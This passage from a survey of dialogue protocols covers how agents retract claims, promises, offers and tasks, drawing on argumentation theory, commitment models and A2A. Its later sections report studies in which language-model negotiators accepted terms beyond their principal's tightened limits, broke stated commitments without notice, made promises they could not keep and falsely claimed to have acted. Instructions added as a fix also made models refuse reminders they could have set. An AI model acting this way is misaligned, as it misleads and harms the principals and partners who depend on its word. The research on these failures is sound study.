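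Krabbe lets a party withdraw an assertion without explanation because dropping part of one's argument is giving in, which needs no justification. A party that withdraws the thesis it set out to defend loses the dispute, or at least the part about that thesis.

Presumptions reverse the burden of proof. In one of Krabbe's examples, Wilma says that the fine skating weather will last and cites the almanac, but Bruce is unimpressed. She replies that he usually trusts the almanac and asks why he doesn't in this case. Bruce now has to argue against the almanac, whereas without the presumption Wilma would have had to argue for it.

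Principles come from what Walton and Krabbe call dark-side commitments, which a party has not stated in the dialogue and may be unaware of, but which others can infer from its background and behaviour. For example, Peter reminds Olga that she has always said she trusted the almanac completely, and she admits it. From then on she can't take it back, because that would be tampering with her own deeply held views.

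This is the weakest part of the scheme for software agents. Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his account of Walton and Krabbe's system because commitments that an agent may not know it has are hard to model computationally. Better modelling would not remove a second problem. A buyer's agent that has relied on a catalogue for years may discover during the dialogue that the catalogue is wrong. A rule against withdrawing principles would stop it from saying so when the information matters most, and an opponent who knows the rule could draw out a principle early and use it against the agent. Krabbe proposes the ban only as one possible rule.

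Axioms work differently from an abandonment rule, which uses leaving as a penalty. Krabbe holds that a party who denies an axiom has thereby abandoned the dialogue. The dialogue ends by definition, without an accusation or a penalty, because the parties agreed to a conversation in which that statement was fixed. If they agreed that the catalogue would settle all questions of size, and the seller's agent then says the catalogue is wrong, they can open another dialogue about how to measure the part. Krabbe's own example is doctors, who may treat a principle of medicine as an axiom among themselves and still debate it in a philosophical discussion.

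### Two rules that spread a retraction

Krabbe wants retraction to be "just a bit costly" even in lenient dialogues, so he uses two rules that make one retraction lead to others.

Internal stability adjustment applies to the retractor's own arguments. For example, Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, and Olga asks why. He replies that, according to John, the almanac predicts it. His argument relies on two unstated premises, that John is right about what the almanac predicts and that the almanac is right about the weather. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter concedes that it may not be much good and cites some weather reports.

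| What Peter does | Peter's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|
| Makes his claim | The weather is holding |
| Argues from the almanac | The weather is holding; John says the almanac says so; John is right; the almanac is right |
| Drops "the almanac is right" | The weather is holding |
| Cites the weather reports | The weather is holding; the weather reports say so |

When Peter withdraws one premise, he loses three, because the premises about John are useful only together with the premise about the almanac. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Krabbe would treat that as a fallacy, since she is attacking a view that Peter no longer defends. If Peter had given any reasons for trusting the almanac, he would have lost those too, and the rule would then apply again to whatever depended on them.

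After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe later restricted the rule to linked arguments, in which the premises support the conclusion only together. If Peter had offered the almanac and the weather reports as independent reasons from the start, dropping the almanac should have left the weather reports in place.

The rule doesn't remove Peter's claim that the weather is holding. He may still believe it and have other grounds for it, so it makes sense to let him keep it in a debate. The rule is riskier in a purchase. If a seller's agent argued "it ships today, because it is in stock" and then withdrew "in stock", "it ships today" would stay on record until the buyer's agent challenged it again. The verifier that He and colleagues built, described in the previous section, would flag the delivery claim at once, which is more useful to someone arranging transport.

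External stability adjustment applies to the other party's arguments. If an argument has premises φ₁, …, φₙ and conclusion χ, a party that accepts every premise must accept χ. A party that rejects χ must therefore give up at least one φᵢ. If that premise was the conclusion of an earlier argument, the party must also give up a premise of that argument.

In Krabbe's example, Peter again argues that the weather is holding because the almanac says so. When Olga asks how he knows what the almanac says, he replies that John told him. Olga says "I see," which concedes that John told him. Peter then asks whether she agrees about the weather, and she does not.

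She now has to work backwards from the conclusion. To reject it, she must reject either that the almanac says so or that the almanac is right, and she chooses the first. But Peter supported that claim by saying John had told him, so she must also reject either that John told him or that John is right. She again chooses the first, and takes back her recent concession that John told him by asking exactly what John said.

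Whether Olga can do this depends on what kind of commitment she withdrew. If it was a free concession, she can take it back. If it was a presumption, she must give Peter a reason. If she had used the statement in an argument of her own, withdrawing it would damage that argument, as happens to Wilma in another dialogue. Wilma cites the almanac's forecast of a good skating season, and Bruce answers that the almanac also forecasts a storm. When Wilma questions the almanac, Bruce can insist that she either accept it or give up her argument based on it. She gives up the argument and turns to the weather reports.

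### Strict dialogues inside lenient ones

A lenient dialogue can still get stuck when a party refuses to accept something that follows from its own commitments. Suppose the seller's agent has conceded that parts in stock ship the same day and that this part is in stock, but won't concede that this part ships today. Krabbe would let the buyer's agent demand a strict dialogue on that question alone, inside the lenient one.

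The strict dialogue allows no retractions except the one that closes it. The buyer's agent tries to derive "this part ships today" from what the seller's agent had conceded before the strict dialogue began. If it fails, the lenient dialogue resumes where it left off. If it succeeds, the seller's agent has to concede the point. Once the lenient rules apply again, the seller's agent can withdraw that concession only if it also gives up at least one of the concessions from which the buyer's agent derived it, either that the part is in stock or that parts in stock ship the same day.

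The strict part is short and concerns only what follows from what. That makes a ban on retraction much easier to justify there than for a whole purchase, because a new stock report can't change whether a conclusion follows from two premises. If a seller's agent learns during the strict dialogue that the item is out of stock, it has to wait until that dialogue ends to say so, which may take a few messages.

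### A party that retracts only what is cheap

Both adjustment rules let the retractor choose what to give up, and a calculating party will give up whatever it needs least. Prakken shows this with an abstract example of Walton and Krabbe's lenient system. In a trade version, the seller's agent claims that a part will last, partly because it is made of steel, and has also conceded that the buyer's machine stands outdoors. The buyer's agent argues that a steel part on an outdoor machine will rust, and the seller's agent grants that this follows.

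The seller's agent must now either accept that the part will rust or withdraw one of its statements. If it withdrew "steel", it would lose its argument that the part will last. It withdraws "outdoors" instead, which none of its arguments depends on. In Prakken's version, nobody has won if the dialogue stops here.

The buyer's agent could have protected itself by getting a firmer commitment. If it had shown that the seller's own installation record listed the machine as installed outdoors, it might have secured the statement as a principle, which the seller's agent could not have withdrawn. A cautious seller's agent will therefore try to keep its concessions free and its assertions few. A party that only doubts and never argues is in the best position, because it has no arguments for the internal rule to damage. Olga, in the example about John, asserts nothing. If her concessions are free,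 she can withdraw them one after another, and Peter has to find a new argument each time.

A strict dialogue slows her down but doesn't stop her. She can escape its result by withdrawing one of the concessions that Peter used, and she'll choose the one she needs least. If she can't concede a withdrawn statement again, ten free concessions let her escape at most ten times. Neither adjustment rule limits how often a party can grant and withdraw the same statement, so a designer who expects such behaviour has to add a limit.

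The rules also place few limits on the seller's agent that said "in stock". Under Krabbe's rules, it may withdraw the statement without giving reasons, because the statement is an assertion, even if the buyer's agent has turned down another supplier because of it. The seller's agent doesn't have to withdraw anything else, because it didn't use the statement in an argument. Krabbe required no explanation because he saw retracting as giving in to an opponent. That makes sense in a debate, where a retraction normally hurts the party that makes it. But a seller's agent that withdraws a stock report isn't giving in to anyone, and it may even benefit. For answers to factual questions, designers would do better to treat a statement as a presumption once the other party has accepted it, so that whoever withdraws it owes a reason.

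### When a retraction loses the dialogue

Prakken's review lists six moves that recur in persuasion protocols: claim, why, concede, retract, since (which gives reasons) and question. A party asked "why φ?" can give reasons for φ or retract it.

His main example is a dispute in which Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul says that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul admits that he was wrong. The basic rule removes only the retracted statement, "my car is safe", from Paul's store and makes no stability adjustment, so he remains committed to the claims that the car has an airbag and that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters.

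Paul's retraction also ends the dialogue under the rules of what Prakken calls pure persuasion, in which only the parties' own views and commitments decide the outcome. With two parties, the one defending the main claim wins as soon as the other concedes it, and loses as soon as it retracts the claim. Retracting any other statement does not decide the outcome.

This gives the parties a strong reason not to retract their main claim, even when they no longer believe it. They can also avoid retracting it by stalling. Prakken shows that in his framework a party can put off losing by challenging every premise the other offers, then every reason given for those premises, and so on. He mentions two remedies. The protocol can include a body of facts that nobody may challenge, or a third party can require the challenger to prove the premise false.

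In Prakken's framework a claim stands only while its defender has answered every attack on it, so if the defender leaves with a challenge unanswered, the other side wins. But a pure persuasion dialogue has no judge, and the result depends on an agent's willingness to admit defeat. Courts avoid this difficulty by having someone else decide. A suspect can be convicted even if he maintains his innocence to the end.

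### Removing a statement from the shared record

In an inquiry, the parties have less reason to hold on to their statements, since nobody wins by having been right at the start. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* sets out a protocol for medical experts, human or artificial, who discuss a patient. The protocol keeps a store for each expert and a shared store of what they have agreed on. An expert who can't justify a diagnosis when asked has to retract it, which removes it from both that expert's store and the shared one.

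A statement can also leave the shared store before anyone retracts it. In the worked example, a psychologist recommends three thyroid tests (TSH, T4 and T3), and a general practitioner agrees to all three. An endocrinologist later asks the psychologist to explain the T3 test. The question alone removes T3 from the shared store, though the psychologist remains committed to it. The psychologist explains that the test would rule out an overactive thyroid. The endocrinologist thinks it unnecessary at this stage, and the psychologist gives way.

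This seems a good arrangement for a shared record because it separates what one expert still believes from what all of them agree on, and it lets an expert reopen a question without accusing a colleague of error. An agent that plans from the shared store will stop relying on the T3 test as soon as somebody doubts it.

The closing rule can partly undo a retraction. When the dialogue ends, the protocol adds the contents of the experts' individual stores to the shared one, except for conflicts, on the assumption that silence means consent. Suppose the psychologist formally retracts the T3 test. The general practitioner, who agreed to it earlier, still has it in store, so the test could return to the shared record at the end unless the protocol counts it as a conflict. This gap would close if an agent retracting a statement also notified everyone who had accepted it and asked each of them to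 keep it or drop it. The buyer's agent that accepted "in stock" needs the same notice if that statement is retracted.

The protocol also limits retraction to diagnoses, recommendations and concerns. An expert who has misread a chart and reported the wrong symptom has no move to retract that observation, although a colleague can contribute a different one. This gap is odd in a medical protocol, because a wrong observation can support several wrong diagnoses.

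### Debates in which a retraction means defeat

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* used Prakken's rules in 192 live debates on a platform called PERSUASIO, all about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Language models debated each other in 144 of them, a person debated a model in 36, and two people debated each other in 12.

The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each took part alone, as a multi-agent system that generated and selected candidate sentences, and as the same system with examples retrieved from a database of political arguments. One debater opened with a left-wing or right-wing claim, and the other argued against it. Each turn could have at most five sentences. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's initial claim or retracting its own. A debate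 counted as a draw if it reached 40 turns, or 30 minutes if a person was involved.

The researchers also asked 3,234 crowdworkers which debaters were more persuasive. Each comparison showed two excerpts of four turns from different debates, and the worker compared the speakers who argued for the same political side. Seven workers judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. To rank the debaters, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ such that

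Pr(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

They fitted it once to the crowdworkers' judgements and once to the debate results, with a draw as half a win for each side. Some debaters ended up in very different places:

| Debater | Place by judged persuasiveness | Place by formal results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
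| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

The models took the first nine places in the crowdworkers' ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and students held five of the top ten places. The two rankings put 38 percent of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. The researchers conclude that language models can sound persuasive without arguing well.

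That conclusion is stronger than the rankings support. The models' average place in the formal ranking was still 8, compared with 14 for the students, and no model finished below fourteenth. The students made only 60 appearances in these debates, fewer than five each on average, so a single result could change a student's rank considerably. Only Mistral Medium, which placed second, never debated a person. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

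The formal results are also a doubtful measure of the quality of arguments. A debater that never concedes or retracts its initial claim will at worst draw, which earns half a win. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* does not report how many debates ended by concession, by retraction or in a draw, so it is unclear how much this matters. If most debates were draws, the ranking would depend largely on the few debaters that conceded or retracted.

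The instructions discouraged giving in. The prompt used to select sentences for the multi-agent versions ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. The experiment therefore can't show how readily these models would retract a claim without such instructions. Its results also don't distinguish a debater who gave in to a good argument, as Krabbe thinks a reasonable person should, from one who gave in too easily.

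Each model also judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. The researchers chose this design because people also decide for themselves when they have lost an argument, but they acknowledge that some models may be more willing than others to admit defeat. For debates that involved a person, GPT-4o labelled the sentences and kept the stores.

Its labels were not very reliable. On a test of 60 sentences, ten for each of the six moves, the three models had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.62. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a labeller misses cases or finds cases that aren't there. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question", which is fairly harmless. With both labels removed, GPT-4o scored about 0.75 on the remaining moves, which include the two that can end a debate. The test's examples of retraction all came from debates between models, because the collection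 of arguments that supplied the other examples contained none. The test therefore didn't measure how well GPT-4o recognises a person's retraction, which may be grudging or half-hearted. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Even rare mistakes matter when a retraction ends the dialogue. If the software wrongly detected a surrender in 1 percent of turns, about a third of debates that should have lasted 40 turns would end early.

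The store can also be wrong even when the labels are correct. Before adding a claim, the software uses a language model to check whether the claim is already in the speaker's store or is "semantically similar" to something there. If so, the software discards the new claim. This keeps the store short, but a revised statement often resembles the one it replaces. If a seller's agent said "we have three left" and now says "we have two left", the software could discard the correction and leave the agent committed to three.

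## Withdrawing promises, offers and tasks

Withdrawing a promise can leave the other party worse off than if the promise had never been made, because that party may already have acted on it. Suppose the seller's agent promises to ship the part on Friday for 90 euros, and the buyer's agent then turns down another supplier and books a courier. If the seller's agent backs out, the buyer has paid the courier for nothing, and the other supplier may have sold out. By contrast, when the seller's agent corrects "in stock" to "not in stock", the buyer's agent knows more than it did before.

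The reasons for withdrawing differ too. An agent should withdraw a statement of fact once it learns that the statement is false, no matter who is worse off as a result. A promise doesn't become false when the agent finds a better customer, and it would be worth very little if the agent could drop it whenever that happened. The rules for undertakings therefore deal mostly with who may cancel them and the consequences of cancelling.

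### Who acts and who may revoke

McBurney and Parsons classify undertakings by who will act and who may revoke them. Revoking an undertaking means cancelling it after the hearer has accepted it but before anyone has acted.

| | The speaker acts | The hearer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker may revoke | Offer: "I can ship on Friday" | Command: "Ship on Friday" |
| Only the hearer may revoke | Promise: "I will ship on Friday" | Entreaty: "I beg you to ship on Friday" |
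| Either may revoke | Proposal: "Shall I ship on Friday?" | Request: "Could you ship on Friday?" |

They present this as one consistent reading of the words and expect usage to vary with culture and setting. English doesn't mark the differences reliably either, since "I can ship on Friday" could be an offer or a promise. Their protocol therefore writes the power to revoke into the message:

PROPOSE(*t*, *i*, α, *E*, *j*, Π).

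At time *t*, agent *i* proposes that agent *j* do α once condition *E* holds, and any agent in the set Π may revoke the proposal. A promise by the seller's agent *S* to the buyer's agent *B* could run like this:

| Move | Effect |
|---|---|
| PROPOSE(1, *S*, ship, payment received, *S*, {*B*}) | The promise enters the shared record |
| ACCEPT(2, *B*, ship, payment received, move 1) | *B* agrees |
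| REVOKE(3, *S*, ship, payment received, move 1) | Not allowed, because *S* is not in {*B*} |
| REVOKE(3, *B*, ship, payment received, move 1) | Allowed, and deletes the promise from the record |

If *S* had written {*S*} instead of {*B*}, the message would have been an offer that *S* could drop. With {*S*, *B*}, it would have been a proposal that either agent could drop. In each case *B* can see who has the power to revoke before it accepts. McBurney and Parsons argue that fixed roles such as "buyer" and "seller" would be too rigid to determine who has this power, because it depends on the type of undertaking and on what has happened in the dialogue.

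Under their rules, however, the dialogue ends as soon as every participant has agreed to an action. With two agents, *B*'s acceptance ends it at step 2, so neither REVOKE in the table could happen. To make revocation possible when it matters, a designer would have to keep the dialogue open until the seller's agent has shipped the part.

The set Π also either lets an agent revoke a promise without penalty or forbids it entirely. *B* may revoke the promise, but *S* may not, even if its warehouse burns down. The ban leaves *S* with no move for announcing that the part won't arrive, and it doesn't get the part shipped.

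### Debtors and creditors

Singh's model of social commitments includes a move for withdrawing a commitment. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) writes C(*x*, *y*, *p*) for a commitment by a debtor *x* to a creditor *y* to bring about *p*. A conditional commitment CC(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) commits *x* to bring about *q* only once *p* holds. For example, "the seller will ship if the buyer pays" is CC(*S*, *B*, pay, ship). When the buyer pays, this becomes C(*S*, *B*, ship), which ends when the seller ships.

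Singh defined six operations on commitments. Delegate and assign replace the debtor or the creditor, and the other four begin or end a commitment:

| Operation | Who performs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The debtor takes on the commitment |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor does what it committed to |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor gives up the commitment without fulfilling it |
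| Release | Creditor, or an authority over both parties | The debtor no longer owes anything |

In these terms, McBurney and Parsons define a promise as a commitment that the creditor may release but the debtor may not cancel. Singh lets the debtor cancel, usually on condition that it takes on another commitment instead, such as paying compensation. Singh's design seems better, because an agent that can't perform will fail under either rule, and a cancellation at least gives the creditor time to find another supplier.

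Yolum and Singh do not allow a protocol to finish while any commitment is pending. If the buyer's agent leaves after the seller's agent has shipped the part, the buyer's agent still owes payment. Breaking off over a false statement made early on is therefore less likely to leave commitments unmet than breaking off over a dispute in the middle of an exchange.

### What the standards provide

Standards for agent communication leave most of the rules on withdrawal to the parties. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published the best-known early agent language. McBurney and Parsons count 10 of its 22 message types as about actions, but they object that its semantics doesn't account for who may revoke what. An agent can send "cancel" to say that it no longer wants another agent to carry out a request. The buyer's agent can call off an order that way, but the message doesn't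 cover a seller's agent that goes back on a promise. To correct a fact, an agent can send "disconfirm", which tells the receiver that one of its beliefs is false.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies communicate, even when their inner workings are hidden. As of April 2026, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed 1.0.0 as the latest released version. When one agent sends another a message, the work that follows can become a task. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists a task's possible states, including submitted, working, completed, failed and canceled.

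General Intelligence Systems' *Protocol Operations*, a guide to the standard, lists 11 operations, including one that cancels a task (CancelTask) but none that edits or withdraws a message. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* states that messages have no delete or update interface. It also tells developers to expect no further updates on a cancelled task "if supported", which suggests that some agents may not offer cancellation.

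A seller's agent that has quoted the wrong price over A2A can therefore only send another message, and the buyer's agent has to infer from the text that the new price replaces the old one. None of the 11 operations specifies whether the buyer owes anything for half-finished work on a cancelled task, or whether the seller must undo that work. Parties that want such rules have to agree on them separately.

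### Paying to leave

Free cancellation works among agents that share a goal. In the contract net protocol of 1980, an agent that had handed out a task could cancel it after another agent had done part of the work. Sandholm and Lesser explain in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001) that this was acceptable because the agents were not self-interested, so the one that lost its effort didn't need compensation. Negotiation systems for self-interested agents traditionally used binding contracts, which neither side could leave.

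Sandholm and Lesser propose leveled-commitment contracts, which set a fee for each party in advance. Either party may leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its fee to the other. A fee of zero means no commitment, and a very high fee makes the contract effectively binding.

Such a contract can make a deal possible where a binding one can't. Suppose a seller has one part left. By Friday another customer will offer either 150 or 60 euros for it, with equal probability, so the seller can expect 105 euros on average if it waits. The buyer can get the same part from a second supplier for 100 euros. The seller won't bind itself for less than 105 euros and the buyer won't pay more than 100, so they can't agree on a binding contract.

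Suppose they now agree on a price of 90 euros and a fee of 20 euros for withdrawing. If the other customer offers 150 euros, the seller withdraws and the buyer goes to the second supplier.

| | Seller receives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The other customer offers 150, and the seller leaves | 150 − 20 = 130 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| The other customer offers 60, and the seller stays | 90 | 90 |
| Average with the contract | 110 | 85 |
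| Average without a contract | 105 | 100 |

Both sides gain from the contract. The seller does not have to accept 60 euros for a part that the buyer values at 100, and can still take the high offer.

The example assumes that the second supplier's price stays at 100 euros. If the buyer turns that supplier down and later has to pay *R*, the two parties' combined average gain is

20 − (*R* − 100)/2.

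The gain from letting the seller leave shrinks as the buyer gives up more by relying on the seller. It falls to zero at *R* = 140, and above that no price and fee could make both sides better off.

A contract could instead name the events that free a party, for instance an offer above 130 euros from somebody else. Sandholm and Lesser see several problems with these contingency contracts. The parties rarely know every event that might matter, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A party may also lie about an event that only it can observe. A seller's agent's claim to have a better offer is as hard to check as a claim that another customer bought the last part. If the seller's agent pays a fee to withdraw, the buyer's agent doesn't need to check, because it receives 20 euros whatever the reason.

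The option to leave also saves work. An agent can bid using a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. It can also offer the same part to several customers at once and pay to leave all but one of the resulting contracts.

Even so, Sandholm and Lesser warn that the benefit isn't obvious, because information can hurt when more than one party acts on it. They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Players who know which option is which both defect and get 2 in total. If the options are unlabelled and the players choose at random, they get 4.5 in total on average. The freedom to respond to new offers could in principle make both parties to a contract worse off in the same way.

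This can happen through strategic waiting, where a party that wants to leave holds on in the hope that the other will leave first and pay the fee. Suppose the seller now has a firm outside offer of 120 euros, and the contract again sets a price of 90 and a fee of 20 for either side. The buyer has a 30 percent chance of finding a supplier at 60 euros, in which case it will leave, since 60 + 20 is less than 90. Otherwise it can only buy elsewhere at 100 and will stay. The seller has to decide whether to leave before it knows whether the buyer will.

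- If the seller leaves, it gets 120 − 20 = 100 euros.
- If it waits, it gets 120 + 20 = 140 euros with probability 0.3 and 90 euros with probability 0.7, an average of 105 euros.

So the seller waits. Seven times out of ten the buyer stays too, and the contract stands, although both would have been better off if the seller had left. The seller would have had 100 euros instead of 90, and the buyer would have paid 100 − 20 = 80 euros instead of 90.

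Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment can still raise both parties' expected payoffs and make new deals possible when agents wait strategically. Their main analysis assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and know how likely outside offers are. Leveled commitment also needs someone to make sure that a departing agent pays, because agents that can disappear and return under another name could otherwise leave without paying.

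Withdrawal fees suit promises better than factual claims. If a seller's agent had to pay 20 euros to correct the claim that an item is in stock, it would have a reason not to tell the buyer that the item had run out. The buyer needs that correction even if the seller would not pay 20 euros to make it.

### Offers that can only improve

Before there is a contract, the parties exchange offers, and an agent may want to take one back. The monotonic concession protocol doesn't allow this. The parties make offers in rounds, and neither may make an offer that is worse for the other side than its own previous one. A seller's agent that has come down from 110 euros to 95 can stay at 95 or go lower, but it can't return to 100. The bargaining ends when the offers meet or when neither side will concede further.

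This rule protects an agent that concedes, because the other side can't respond by raising its demands. Yolum and Singh use the same idea to get a purchase started between agents that don't trust each other. In their example, a customer values the goods at 11 dollars and the merchant values them at 9, so a sale at 10 would gain each of them a dollar. But the customer risks losing its 10 dollars if it pays first, and the merchant risks losing the goods if it ships first, so the sale doesn't take place if each waits for the other.

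The customer can commit in steps. It first commits to pay if the goods arrive, which is safe. Then it commits to pay if the merchant commits to deliver, which leaves it owing money even if the merchant doesn't deliver. An unconditional commitment to pay is the riskiest. If both sides strengthen their commitments in turn, neither is ever much more committed than the other, and an agent whose partner stops cooperating can stop with a small loss.

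A ban on worse offers assumes that an agent's limits stay the same. But the agent's principal, the person or organisation it represents, may change its mind. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how language models handle this. In the benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, models negotiate refunds, bills, sales and similar matters with a scripted counterparty. A simulated principal tells the model which terms it may accept on its own, which it must ask about first, and which it must never accept. In 30 percent of situations the principal tightens its limit at the third turn.

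Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios each. Of the agreements they reached after the limit had changed, 15 percent were worse than the current limit allowed. These included 13 percent that met only the old limit and about 2 percent that met neither. The models could have used one turn to ask the principal before accepting. They ranged from very small to 120 billion parameters and did little or no reasoning before each answer, so stronger systems may well do better.

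Liu's counterparty either accepts a proposal or makes a new offer, so the test mainly measures whether a model remembers the new limit. In other negotiations, an old offer can still be open when the limit changes. If the seller's agent has asked for 95 euros and its principal then raises the minimum to 100, the agent can't raise its price to comply under monotonic concession. If the buyer's agent accepts 95, the seller's agent has sold below its limit.

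The buyer's agent can't tell a real change of instructions from a bargaining trick. The sensible compromise is probably to let an agent withdraw an open offer for any reason until the other side accepts it, and to charge a fee for withdrawing after that. An agent could also put an expiry time on each offer, which would limit the damage from a late change.

### Promises broken without notice

Many language-model agents bargain without any of these rules. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, a Stanford study from May 2026, shows how they behave when nothing enforces their promises. Two agents share a supply of resources such as silicon and fiber, and each has private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. In each of the game's four rounds, they send each other up to five messages and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for a resource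 exceed the supply, both get nothing.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, against each other and against copies of themselves. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so they attribute the failures to the interaction.

Exchanging messages helped a great deal, although the messages were not binding. In the scenarios with the most conflict, copies of the same model earned 63.2 percent of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18.0 percent without them. Even so, the agents asked for too much in 15.7 percent of all rounds. The rate was 24.7 percent where their interests conflicted most and 6.9 percent where they were fully compatible.

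The study's name for an unannounced broken commitment is "agreement abandonment". A round counts if three things hold:

- An agent publicly said what it would do, specifically enough for its partner to rely on it.
- Its purchase differed materially from what it had said.
- It did not publicly revise, retract or renegotiate the commitment beforehand.

By this definition, an agent can break a commitment even if the partner has not accepted anything. Agents broke commitments in 17.1 percent of all rounds, 7.4 percent of rounds with the best joint result, and 41.7 percent of rounds where the agents asked for too much. These figures imply that agents asked for too much in about 38 percent of rounds with a broken commitment, compared with 11 percent of other rounds.

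The 17.1 percent is a rough estimate. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned the labels, and its agreement with human annotators on 40 rounds was good but not excellent (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model could also see how each round ended, which may have made it more likely to find a broken commitment in the failed ones. The definition of a commitment is also broad enough to include "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone", which many people wouldn't call a promise.

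Some agents seem to have forgotten their own proposals. In their private reasoning, they worked out a new purchase without mentioning the plan they had suggested. Others dropped a plan once they noticed a more rewarding one. In one round, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied to it, told the partner that it was leaning toward fiber, and then bought nine units of silicon. That could be retaliation, but the study leaves distinguishing deliberate betrayal from confusion to future work.

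Showing the agents each other's projects barely reduced broken commitments. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini with this information, the share of rounds with broken commitments fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent, while the share with excess demand fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent.

The agents also made the opposite mistake of sticking to early plans. In 339 rounds of games with an unchanged scenario, they avoided excess demand but missed the best joint result. They could have improved by changing their purchases, but in 29.2 percent of these cases they repeated them exactly. Pairs that kept their shared history did this 40.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent where one agent's memory was wiped after every round. In the games where agents could see each other's projects, the rate rose from 23.1 to 46.7 percent, apparently because they settled on a plan early and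 never reconsidered it.

A penalty for every change of plan would discourage broken commitments, but it would also give agents another reason to stick with poor plans. A better rule would require notice, since the definition of abandonment excuses a change that the agent announces. Each agent could restate its planned purchase before purchases become final, and a changed figure would reopen the discussion. The notice has to come early enough to be useful, unlike in one game where an agent proposed a split, its partner agreed, and the agent openly went back on it in the last message.

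### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent may also make promises that its tools and set-up give it no way to keep, which Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Empty Commitments*. A chatbot may say that it will send a reminder tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes. It may promise an email when it has no email tool, or say that a colleague will call when it has no way to contact one. In a related failure, an agent that has a scheduler promises a reminder but never sets one.

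Tang and colleagues gave four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests to do something later. With no tools and no information about their set-up, the models failed in 45.9 percent of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2 percent and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4 percent, mostly because it said that it couldn't do what the user asked.

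GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, and human annotators found that the checking system flagged too many responses. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the four smaller models still have a failure rate of at least 31.5 percent. The failure rate also depends on the choice of requests. Just over half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and on real voice-assistant commands the smaller models failed in 26.2 percent of responses.

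The researchers tried three remedies: telling the models the facts about their set-up, giving them explicit instructions about what they could promise, and having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the four smaller models. These models had a failure rate of 45.9 percent without tools and 14.8 percent with a scheduler.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
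|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Knowing the facts helped only when the models had no suitable tool. Instructions made them more careful but also led them to refuse reminders they could have set. Rewriting the reply worked best, but it only removes the promise of a reminder the agent hasn't scheduled, so the user still gets no reminder.

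A seller's agent might promise to message a buyer's agent as soon as a part is back in stock, even though it runs only when somebody sends it a message. The buyer's agent hears nothing and may conclude that the part is still unavailable. A right to cancel wouldn't help, because the seller's agent isn't running and so can't announce that it will break its promise. The buyer's agent could ask for proof, such as a task number, that the seller's agent has scheduled the message. It could also insist on a date after which it treats the promise as lapsed and looks elsewhere.

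## Ending the dialogue as a penalty for contradiction

An agent with no other means of enforcement may end the dialogue as a penalty, because it can leave without anyone's help. A withdrawal fee needs somebody to collect it, and proof of a scheduled message has to come from the agent that made the promise. Under a strict abandonment rule, the buyer's agent leaves at the first step where the seller's commitment store contains a contradiction.

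A seller's agent triggers the rule if it says "not in stock" without first withdrawing "in stock", even if another customer bought the part in the meantime. In free text, the buyer's agent can rely only on a detector's warnings, so in practice it leaves at the first one. The designer also has to decide whether the buyer's agent may come back later and whether it tells other buyers why it left. In the simplest form of the rule, it does neither.

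The argument for the rule has three premises:

- A party that contradicts itself is probably dishonest.
- A party that expects to lose its partner over a lie will not tell it.
- Leaving early limits how much a dishonest partner can take.

### How often the flagged party is a liar

Suppose that 5 percent of sellers' agents are liars and that a dialogue lasts 20 turns. The detector flags 60 percent of the liars at some point. It also has a 2 percent chance per turn of flagging an honest agent, either because it misreads a sentence or because the agent reports a real change without a formal withdrawal. Over 20 turns, an honest agent's chance of being flagged at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

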